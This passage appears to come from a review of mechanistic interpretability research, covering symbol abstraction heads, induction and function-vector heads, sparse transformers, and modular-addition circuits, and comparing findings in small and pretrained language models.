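Model size matters too. On the 50-token task, Li and Webb compared the 12-layer model with one that had two layers, two heads per layer and 0.5 million parameters. When accuracy converged, the flip rate was 0% in the large model and 96% in the small one. They suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the statistical solution. The comparison shows that a small model can reach the general mechanism first, while a large model trained on the same data initially solves the task another way. It doesn't show whether depth, width or number of heads was responsible, because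 the models differed in all three.

The architecture made less difference. With 10,000 tokens, the flip rate was still 100% when either each position had its own MLP weights or each layer used one matrix for queries, keys and values. It was about 90% when a small network replaced the dot product in attention. A plain MLP with no attention also reached 100% in all five runs, but needed about twice as many training steps.

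An MLP can't have symbol abstraction heads, so a 100% flip rate doesn't mean that two models share a circuit. The test was also less specific for the MLP because it has no separate stream for each position, so Li and Webb had to add the difference vector to its entire hidden state. The result shows that the MLP represents the rule in a consistent direction, but they acknowledge that how it computes the rule remains unknown.

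In a second task, the models had to recall which attribute followed each name. Restricting each token to one role lowered the flip rate from 100% to 44%, so the effect also occurs outside ABA and ABB patterns.

### The circuit in pretrained models

Li and Webb based their task on Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which studied the same two rules in pretrained models. Llama-3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, completed 95% of the patterns after two examples made of random tokens. It used three groups of heads:

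- Symbol abstraction heads in early layers work out whether the last token of each example plays role A or B.
- Symbolic induction heads in middle layers use the examples to predict the role of the missing token.
- Retrieval heads in later layers find the token in the query that has this role and copy it to the output.

Yang and colleagues needed to separate heads that carry a role from heads that carry a particular token. Leaving out one of the two examples, their prompts looked like this:

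| | Example | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt (ABA) | dog cup dog | sun hat | sun |
| Second prompt (ABB) | cup dog dog | hat sun | sun |

The answer to both is "sun". If a head carries the token "sun", patching its output from the second prompt into the first changes nothing. If it carries the rule "repeat the second item", the patched model should answer "hat", because "hat" is second in the first prompt. Patching the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads had this second effect. A separate comparison, which kept the rule the same and swapped the query tokens, identified the retrieval heads.

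When Yang and colleagues ablated the highest-scoring heads of each type in Llama, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they ablated the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to ablate nearly all heads to get the same effect. The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from ordinary induction heads, since the two scores had a correlation of only 0.13. The outputs of the first two groups also kept some information about the particular tokens, so their roles are only approximately abstract.

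Li and Webb's models reproduced the first stage of this circuit but not the other two. Shallow depth isn't an obvious explanation, because 12 layers are enough for three stages in sequence. Overall size is harder to rule out, because Li and Webb used a GPT-2 configuration, and Yang and colleagues found the mechanism in Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models but got more equivocal results for GPT-2.

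The task may be a better explanation. Li and Webb gave only one example per prompt and usually used only two rules, so once the model has identified the third token's role, it has a yes-or-no signal that determines the answer. It has no sequence of roles to extend. The query tokens also always occupy the same two positions, so the model doesn't need a general search to find the right one. Li and Webb suspect that more rules, and more uncertainty about which one applies, would produce the later heads, but they haven't tested this.

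### Memorizing and generalizing on Markov chains

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, varied data diversity in a different task and traced the circuit for each outcome. They used Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had 10 states and its own table of 100 transition probabilities. They fixed a set of K chains before training, then trained two-layer transformers with MLPs to predict the next state in sequences generated from those chains.

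A model can do this in two general ways. It can estimate the probabilities from the sequence in front of it, which works for any chain, or it can recognize which of the K training chains produced the sequence and recall that chain's table. Either method can use single states or pairs of neighbouring states, so there are four possible algorithms. The trained models went through phases that matched all four:

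| | Single states | Pairs of states |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizing | Average the states seen so far and predict from their frequencies | Use an induction head to find what followed earlier occurrences of the current state |
| Memorizing | Use the frequencies to recognize the chain, then recall its table | Use the pairs to recognize the chain, then recall its table |

The circuit for memorizing with pairs is the least familiar. The first attention layer and MLP turn each pair of neighbouring states into a vector λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, and the second MLP combines the average with the current state s_n to make a prediction:

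φ_n = (1/n) Σ_i λ(s_{i−1}, s_i)

prediction = ψ(s_n, φ_n)

Here ψ is what the second MLP computes, and φ_n is called a task vector because it identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues replaced one chain's task vector with another's, the model's predictions followed the second chain's table.

Which circuit appears depends on K, the number of chains. All the models began by predicting from the frequencies of single states. Those trained on fewer than about 94 chains went on to memorize, while those trained on more abruptly formed the induction circuit. Up to an estimated 7,000 chains, the models eventually switched from this circuit to memorizing. Above that number, they should keep generalizing however long they train.

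The lower boundary on the number of chains depends on whether the model forms the induction circuit before it memorizes the chains. The circuit takes about the same time to form for any number of chains above the boundary, while memorizing takes longer when there are more chains. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the speed of each process. Slowing the induction circuit's learning, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the boundary. Giving the second MLP the identity of the chain, which made memorizing easier, raised it about tenfold. In 64 runs that each used 94 chains and differed only in random seed, some models formed the induction circuit early and others did not form it within 50,000 steps.

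The upper boundary of 7,000 is an extrapolation from how quickly the switch to memorizing slowed as K increased, and a second method gave about 5,000. The boundary seems to depend on the model's capacity. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, removing one hidden layer from the second MLP cut the boundary by a factor of ten, and the boundary grew roughly exponentially with the size of the task vector, up to about 100 dimensions. This suggests that a larger model could memorize data on which a smaller one keeps generalizing.

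The simplified circuit could also generalize without an induction head if its task vector could hold all 100 transition probabilities and it trained on enough chains. Good predictions on new chains therefore don't prove that a model uses an induction head.

### Few symbols and one template

In both studies, low data diversity favoured mechanisms that depend on the particular training examples. Li and Webb's low-diversity models started with a statistical solution and later developed a general one, whereas some of Gibson and colleagues' models generalized first and memorized later. Longer training therefore doesn't reliably make a small model's mechanism more general. The order probably differed because memorizing lowered the training loss even after Gibson and colleagues' models could generalize, since recognizing a known chain gives better predictions from a short sequence than counting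 does. In the ABA task, the general rule already gives the right answer every time.

Adhikari's two-head model was trained on far less varied data than nearly all these models. Its task has 60 possible sequences, compared with about 11 million possible prompts in Li and Webb's 50-token task. But such a small model has little capacity to store a lookup table, so memorizing is probably not the main problem. Limited capacity can even favour a general mechanism, as it did in the two-layer model on the 50-token task.

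The fixed format is a bigger concern because the third position always indicates which name to subtract, much as a token restricted to role A always indicates ABA. Natural text has no such shortcut, so if GPT-2 lacks the subtracting circuit, the small model's data may explain the difference as much as its size does.

A factorial experiment that tests every combination of name count and format could show whether the two have separate effects. Li and Webb found that a larger vocabulary alone produced the first stage of Llama's circuit, but not the other two.

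### Transformers with few connections

The other approach keeps a more realistic task and simplifies the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest entries in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many dimensions.

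Most of the models had eight layers, a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, with separate input and output embeddings. Because there are as many dimensions as tokens, each token can have its own axis, unlike in GPT-2. Gao and colleagues also added a full table of bigram scores, so that the sparse weights didn't have to store which token usually follows which.

To find circuits, they wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could perform the task when every other node was fixed at its average value. A node here is a single neuron or a single dimension that a layer reads or writes, and an edge is one nonzero weight. The sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted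 code about equally well.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP contains one neuron that detects an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. Each of the 26 heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit has about 197,000 weights, although closing a string is a much easier task than IOI.

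A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and another detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. This suggests that the circuit will fail on long lists, because extra tokens dilute the average. Suppose two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average drops to 0.05, and the model should treat it as a flat list. Gao and colleagues confirmed that both the full sparse model and dense models of similar ability make this mistake on long lists.

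The circuit found in the sparse model led to a correct prediction about how other models behave. But a dense model could fail on long lists for other reasons, so researchers would also need to find the averaging head in it.

### Costs and doubts

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, partly because modern chips are designed for dense matrices. Making the weights sparser at a fixed model size shrinks the circuits but worsens prediction. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant shrinks the circuits and improves prediction. However, Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

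Even in these models, harder tasks gave less tidy circuits. In the bracket circuit, the six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, so a researcher would struggle to find the circuit without already knowing the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models.

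The search for small circuits can also mislead. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, largely replicated the smaller circuits on natural-language tasks. It then ran the same search on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. The search had apparently built a circuit for a task the model doesn't perform.

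In another test, the full model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The search used only sentences in which the names had different genders. Many of the circuits it found always failed when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time. These circuits probably chose the pronoun opposite in gender to the second name. The tests mostly set nodes outside the circuit to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values, which may give more faithful circuits. The post treats its results as evidence against the search method, not against sparse training. Gao and colleagues confirmed that removing their circuits severely damaged performance, but they concede that the circuits don't meet the strictest standards of faithfulness.

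### Bridges to dense models

A sparse model would be more useful if it explained an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model together with bridges, learned maps that translate between the two models' residual streams before each attention and MLP layer. Training penalized translation errors. It also penalized differences between the dense model's predictions and those of mixed runs, which start in one model and finish in the other.

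They then changed one dimension in the sparse model and translated the change into a four-layer dense model. In the first test, they made the signal for a double quotation mark resemble the signal for a single one, and the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the second, they changed a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model's prediction moved in the expected direction, but less strongly.

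These two cases show that the dense model has directions that correspond to the sparse model's signals and affect the dense model's output, but its layers may compute those signals through different connections. The sparse model was also trained to imitate this particular dense model, so the match doesn't show that two models trained separately would learn the same circuit. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest bridging to a large model on only a narrow set of tasks, which would take fewer resources than explaining the whole model.

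### Transformers with few active neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, kept the weights dense and limited how many neurons could be active. Their main model has five layers, a 256-dimensional residual stream, and separate input and output embeddings. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute at each token.

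In this setting, the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per MLP as a dense model with the same prediction loss (8,192 versus 1,024), but its neurons were much easier to describe. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to predict when the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model, compared with 61% for the dense model with equal loss, 67% for a dense model of equal width, and 50% for guessing.

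For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons preserved 95% of the probability of "eat". Korznikov and colleagues repeated the search on 15 more prompts, and 14 reached 95% within 50 neurons, with a median circuit size of 12. These numbers aren't comparable with Gao and colleagues' 12 nodes, because each circuit was found for a single prompt and the count includes only MLP neurons, with attention left intact. Removing the 11 neurons still left "eat" with about 20% of its original probability, so other parts of the model contributed.

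Because the model's neurons are known, researchers can use it to test methods that try to recover features from dense models. Korznikov and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's output from a few learned features, with transcoders, which predict the output from the layer's input. The transcoder's features were closer to the real neurons' output vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for the sparse autoencoder's. A sparse autoencoder can therefore rebuild a layer's output well from features that differ from those the layer uses to compute it.

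Korznikov and colleagues also compressed one of the sparse MLPs into a dense one with an eighth as many neurons. Each original neuron was represented mainly by about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 original ones. This supports the idea that superposition can hide a simple computation while leaving its function mostly unchanged. But the dense MLP was trained only to copy the sparse one, so the experiment shows that a dense layer can work this way, but dense layers in pretrained models may not. The whole model was also trained only on children's stories, and the researchers expect that it can't handle abstract reasoning or world knowledge.

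## Induction and addition in small and large models

Researchers have traced two mechanisms from small models to pretrained ones especially closely. Elhage and colleagues found the first, the induction head, in two-layer models. The second, which a one-layer model learned, adds numbers by rotating around a circle. Pretrained models contain recognizably similar mechanisms, but showing that these serve the same purpose is harder.

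### How an induction head predicts a repeat

Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. This is the pattern A B … A, with "Mrs" as A and "Dursley" as B. An induction circuit predicts B in two steps:

1. At "Dursley", a head in an early layer attends one token back and writes into the residual stream that the previous token was "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head in a later layer compares the current token with these marks. The best match is at "Dursley", so the head attends there and copies "Dursley" to the output.

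The circuit doesn't store which words go together, so it works even for random tokens.

The second step needs K-composition, which an ordinary one-layer model can't have because its key at "Dursley" contains no information about the token before it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested whether this is the real obstacle by mixing each key with the one before it:

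new k_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_{j−1}

Here s is a learned number between 0 and 1. The key at "Dursley" can now include information about "Mrs" without help from another head. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text, which they otherwise barely do, and deeper models improved sooner in training.

A large model may produce the same behaviour with a different circuit. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of induction heads that use Q-composition. When "Mrs" appears a second time, a head in an earlier layer attends to the first "Mrs" and copies that token's position, and the induction head then attends one position further on. Their own models couldn't do this because they never add position information to the residual stream.

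Their definition of an induction head covers both circuits. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and raise the model's score for that token as the next one. Finding such a head in a large model therefore shows that the behaviour transfers, but not which circuit produces it.

### Causal evidence in small models, correlations in large ones

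Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning means using earlier parts of the input to predict later parts, without any change to the weights. They measured it by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th. They studied 34 models and graded their own evidence by model type:

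| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large, with MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In the small attention-only models, nearly all the in-context learning came from induction heads. The evidence is weaker for models with MLPs, because their in-context learning could also come from interactions between attention and MLP layers, which removing a head also disrupts.

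Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. The main evidence for these models is that induction heads formed in the same period that the loss difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is about 1.44 bits), between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Both changes happened in every model with more than one layer. But for the large models they had only about 15 snapshots of training, so the two changes may coincide less exactly than they appear to. Heads may also start composing in many other ways at that point. Olsson and colleagues considered this the most compelling alternative explanation, since a large model has more heads available for other composed mechanisms.

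They also examined individual heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. One matched words between English, French and German sentences. Another was tested on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". It attended to earlier lines of the same category, with about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. Both heads also passed the test on random tokens. These examples make it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying in large models, but a few chosen heads aren't enough to determine how much of the model's in-context learning comes from induction heads.

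### A second kind of head

The term "in-context learning" often refers to few-shot learning, which is more specific than a falling loss. The prompt gives several examples of a task and then a new case, such as "hot → cold, tall → short, big →". A head that only copies can't provide the answer, "small", because that word isn't in the prompt.

Earlier research had found another mechanism for such prompts, in which certain heads write a function vector, a compact representation of the task, into the residual stream. Adding this vector there can make the model do the task even when the prompt has no useful examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 pretrained models: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

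To score a head as a function-vector head, they averaged its output over normal prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with that average. The head's score is how much the replacement helped the model give the correct answer. For induction, they measured how much a head attends to the correct token in repeated random sequences.

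Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common, and in the rest the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores are correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

This correlation can make ablation results misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. They then removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads, and also did the reverse. With the function-vector heads kept, most of the accuracy loss from removing induction heads disappeared.

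| Model size | Effect on few-shot accuracy | Effect on the loss difference between tokens 50 and 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | Similar for both kinds of head | Neither kind matters more than random heads |
| Over 345 million | Function-vector heads matter more, increasingly so with size | Induction heads matter more |
| Over 1 billion | Induction heads matter about as much as random heads | Induction heads still matter more, by a shrinking margin |

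Few-shot learning therefore depends mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models. This doesn't directly contradict Olsson and colleagues, because they measured the loss difference, and Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more by that measure in most of the models. Induction heads are well suited to predicting later tokens in ordinary text, which often repeat earlier names and phrases.

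The results for the smallest models are harder to reconcile. Pythia 70M has six layers and MLPs, like some of the small models in which Olsson and colleagues found strong causal evidence. The different ablation methods could explain the discrepancy. Pythia 70M has only 48 heads, so protecting the top 2% means protecting about one head, compared with about 20 in Pythia 6.9B. The size trend is more convincing among the larger models, where the protected group is large enough for a meaningful comparison.

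### Existing in a large model and explaining its behaviour

Induction heads exist in large pretrained models. Yin and Steinhardt found them at every model size they tested, with fairly similar scores. Whether they explain in-context learning in these models depends on the task.

Circuits found in small transformers apply to large pretrained models on some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested pretrained models on synthetic token sequences that they had to learn to predict from the context. It reports that removing all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect, so the number of heads removed doesn't explain the damage.

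The balance between induction heads and function-vector heads depends on architecture and task, not only on model size. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared a conventional model with one that gained layers during training and one that runs some of its layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the loss difference. This agrees with Yin and Steinhardt. But the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the conventional one did.

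Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads also help models learn a more complex mechanism, function-vector heads, that later replaces them. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy also started rising when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did. Suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form would test the idea directly, but Yin and Steinhardt leave this to future work.

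Large models can also use the structure of an induction circuit for tasks other than copying tokens. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, where the prompt's examples give sums that are one too high, such as "1+1=3". It found heads that each write a different piece of a "+1" function at the equals sign, in an arrangement that resembles an induction circuit. The same groups of heads appeared in Llama 3, Llama 2 and Mistral, although some were weaker in Mistral. These heads didn't overlap with function-vector heads, so the two categories that Yin and Steinhardt compared don't cover everything large models do with examples.

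### Adding numbers by rotation

In modular addition, sums wrap around like hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. It has four attention heads, an MLP layer with 512 neurons, separate input and output embeddings, and no layer normalization. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

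The model learned to treat numbers as angles. With 12 numbers instead of 113, its algorithm looks like this:

1. The embedding matrix represents each number by the cosine and sine of an angle. If each step is 30 degrees, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180.
2. The attention and MLP layers add the angles with trigonometric identities. The cosine of the sum is cos 240° cos 180° − sin 240° sin 180° = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5. A similar identity gives a sine of 0.87. These are the coordinates of 60 degrees, where 2 is.
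3. The output weights give each candidate answer c a score of cos(30° × (8 + 6 − c)). This is highest, at 1, when c is 2.

With a single circle, a small error could change the answer, because the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score 0.87, close to the correct answer's score. The model therefore uses several circles with different step sizes and adds up the scores. If a second circle has steps of 150 degrees, 1 and 3 score −0.87 on it, which brings their totals to 0. The correct answer totals 2, and its closest competitors, 0 and 4, total 1 each. Nanda and colleagues' main model used five circles.

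To test this account, they removed the five frequencies (one for each circle) from the output, which reduced performance to chance. Removing all the other frequencies instead lowered the loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with the trigonometric formulas that the account predicts for them, which raised the loss by only 3%. This is about as complete as a circuit explanation gets, but it depends on an unusually convenient task, where researchers can enumerate every input and a single circuit performs the whole computation.

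### Clocks, pizzas and other solutions

Even on this task, a small change to the architecture can change which algorithm a network learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer learned the rotation method, which they call the Clock. When they fixed the attention weights to be equal across all tokens, the model instead learned a method they call the Pizza.

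The Pizza algorithm averages the two numbers' positions on the circle. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210 degrees, and the midpoint of 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, is at 30 degrees. Both lie on the same line through the centre, and each possible sum has its own line. The model only needs to work out which line the midpoint is on, like finding a slice of pizza. ReLU neurons can do this easily, while the Clock algorithm needs to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible.

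The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock doesn't. If the two numbers are opposite each other, the midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines meet. On the 12-hour circle, 10 + 4 and 7 + 1 both have this midpoint, although the answers are 2 and 8. The scores for one circle show the difference, with w as the angle per step:

Clock: score(c) = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

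The extra factor is zero for numbers on opposite sides of a circle. Zhong and colleagues used this prediction to tell the algorithms apart. With only one circle left in its embeddings, the model with fixed attention was right on 32.8% of inputs, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular distances between the two numbers. With three circles, it was right on 91.4%, because different circles fail on different pairs.

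As models were allowed to rely more on attention, they switched from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm. Wider models needed stronger attention to switch. Training a wider version of a Clock model on the same data could therefore produce a Pizza model.

Many networks used neither. Among those that solved the task, 34% of the one-layer models had clearly circular embeddings, compared with 10%, 12% and 6% of models with two, three and four layers. Zhong and colleagues set a strict threshold for "circular" and deliberately weakened attention in many of these models, so the figures don't describe ordinary transformers. But they suggest that the best-understood solution becomes less common with even one extra layer.

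How much this diversity matters depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks share a more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the sets overlap at the correct answer. This supports weak universality, a term Chughtai, Chan and Nanda introduced in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). But the more abstract description predicts less, since it doesn't by itself explain why Pizza circles, unlike Clock circles, fail on opposite numbers.

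The modular circuit can also form as part of a slightly larger task. *Assign and Add* (2026) trained a small model on problems that combine variable assignment with modular addition. The activity of a neuron in the model's second MLP layer almost perfectly matched the pattern that theory predicts for modular addition. This is evidence that the circuit transfers between small task-trained models, which is a smaller step than transfer to a model trained on text.

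### How ordinary addition differs

The addition in pretrained models' training data is mostly ordinary addition, in which 8 + 6 is 14. A circle of 12 numbers can't distinguish 14 from 2, because both are at the same point. The model also has to represent the number's size, either with a much larger circle or with a value along one direction that grows with the number.

How a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained 300-million-parameter transformers from scratch on sums with two kinds of number. In the first experiment, every number was below 1,000 and fitted in a single token. Nothing wrapped around, so the task did not favor one set of circles over another, and what the model learned varied with the optimizer and the random seed.

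In the second experiment, numbers had up to nine digits, and each token held three of them. Each token of the answer is then

c_i = (a_i + b_i + carry) mod 1000

so ordinary addition now contains modular addition. All these models learned features with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A feature with period 10 repeats every 10 numbers and so tracks the last digit, while one with period 2 tracks whether a number is odd or even. The periods depend on the number system. When Fu and colleagues used base 15 instead, the models learned to separate numbers by their remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In the task of Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, 113 is prime, so every circle goes through all 113 numbers before repeating and none has a natural advantage.

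### Four accounts of addition in pretrained models

The first link between the modular circuit and pretrained models was Fourier features, which are directions in which a number's representation rises and falls periodically as the number increases, like the cosines and sines above. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found them in GPT-2 XL after fine-tuning it on addition. MLP layers mainly used features with long periods to estimate the size of the answer, and attention layers mainly used features with short periods to determine properties such as whether it was odd or even. Removing these features made the model worse at addition, which shows that it relied on them but not how it combined them.

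Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized pretrained models. They described each number's representation as a helix, which combines circles of several periods with a linear component that grows with the number. They argued that the models add by rotating these helices, much like the Clock algorithm. Replacing parts of the residual stream with values from a fitted helix preserved much of the models' ability to add. This is good evidence that the helix contains the information the models use, but they could be combining the numbers by a method other than rotation.

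Nikankin and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of matching answers. For example, they classified one neuron in layer 30 as responding to results between 4 and 6. It raised the scores of "5", "05" and "005", but also of unrelated numbers such as "948" and "891". The researchers ablated neurons according to their patterns and showed that these patterns help predict which sums a neuron matters for. This supports the labels, but the neurons could still form a more regular mechanism together.

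In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described two parallel paths for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the rough size of the answer. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95. The researchers traced them using a more interpretable replacement for the model's MLP layers, then tested them by changing features in the original model. The tests support the role of particular features, but the traced paths may leave out computations that the replacement doesn't capture.

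These accounts are partly compatible. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 follows a simple rule and also has a period of 10. The two paths in Claude, which compute rough size and last digit, correspond to the long and short periods in GPT-2 XL. The accounts differ mainly on whether the parts form one systematic calculation. A rotation should work for all pairs of numbers in its range, while a collection of heuristics should fail where too few of them apply. The studies also used different models and methods, so each could be right about its own model.

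### What month is six months after August?

Calendar questions allow a more direct comparison with the small models, because they are modular addition in words. For example, six months after August (month 8) is February (month 2). Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1 8B first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in ordinary addition, and then converts 14 to "February". It doesn't use a Clock with 12 positions, even though it also represents the months in a circle.

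They showed this by patching between the two kinds of question. They looked for a small set of directions in the layer 18 residual stream that held the sum, and copied the values along those directions from one prompt into another.

- When they copied the values from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Its accuracy on the month predicted by the sum was comparable to its normal accuracy on such questions.
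- When they copied the values from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, not 2. Across all month questions, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

The second result is hard to explain if the model adds on a 12-position circle, where 14 and 2 would be the same. The method also showed that when the model got a month question wrong, it had still computed the right sum in 63% of the tests but then failed to convert it to a month. For example, the right sum for twenty months after October is 30.

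Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP at layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in the layer instead left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which together represent the sum. For example, one neuron with period 10 responds similarly to 06:00 and 16:00.

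This helps connect the earlier accounts, because each neuron looks like a heuristic on its own, but neurons with the same period add up to a direction on a circle that points to the correct sum. Llama's neurons also resemble those in the small model of Nanda and colleagues, where groups of neurons shared a frequency. Both models need a way to multiply information about the two numbers. The small model does this with attention and ReLU neurons, while Llama's gated MLP layers multiply two signals directly. On calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one of these signals for each number.

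The idea of adding with periodic features transfers to Llama, but the circuit doesn't. Llama uses periods that suit decimal numbers even when the question has a period of 7, 12 or 24. How it uses them is still somewhat uncertain. Feucht and colleagues had to make the periodic features ten times stronger than normal to steer the model towards a different sum, which suggests that later layers also rely on other information. They studied only one model and don't assume that others work the same way.

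### From grokking to pretraining

The small addition models are also known for grokking, where a model first memorizes its training examples and only generalizes much later. The model of Nanda and colleagues soon got every training pair right but did badly on new pairs until around epoch 10,000. The circular circuit formed gradually between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, while the memorized solution was still in place. Weight decay then removed the memorized solution, and accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly.

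The small addition model grokked under conditions unlike normal pretraining. It trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, and it didn't grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization. With enough training data, the delay between memorizing the training examples and generalizing to new ones disappeared.

Fu and colleagues followed number features during the pretraining of a 300-million-parameter transformer on web text. The features strengthened smoothly, although induction heads form abruptly in ordinary language models. A circuit that appears suddenly after a memorizing phase in a grokking experiment therefore may not develop that way in pretraining.

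The same periodic pattern can also arise for different reasons in small and large models. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained model they examined, but also in counts of how often each number appears in the training text. For example, people use round numbers more often, and this alone creates a pattern that repeats every 10.

They therefore tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored near 0 after training on the same text, even though its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. When they replaced every number in the transformer's training text with a random one, drawn according to how often each number appeared overall, the peaks remained but the score fell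 to chance.

A Fourier peak in a pretrained model is therefore weak evidence that it uses anything like the small model's circuit. Fu and colleagues criticize earlier studies, including that of Nanda and colleagues, for inferring too much from such peaks. The criticism applies less to the one-layer model, where ablations and the weights also support the explanation, than to a new model where the peaks are the only evidence.

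## Comparing circuits across pretrained models of different sizes

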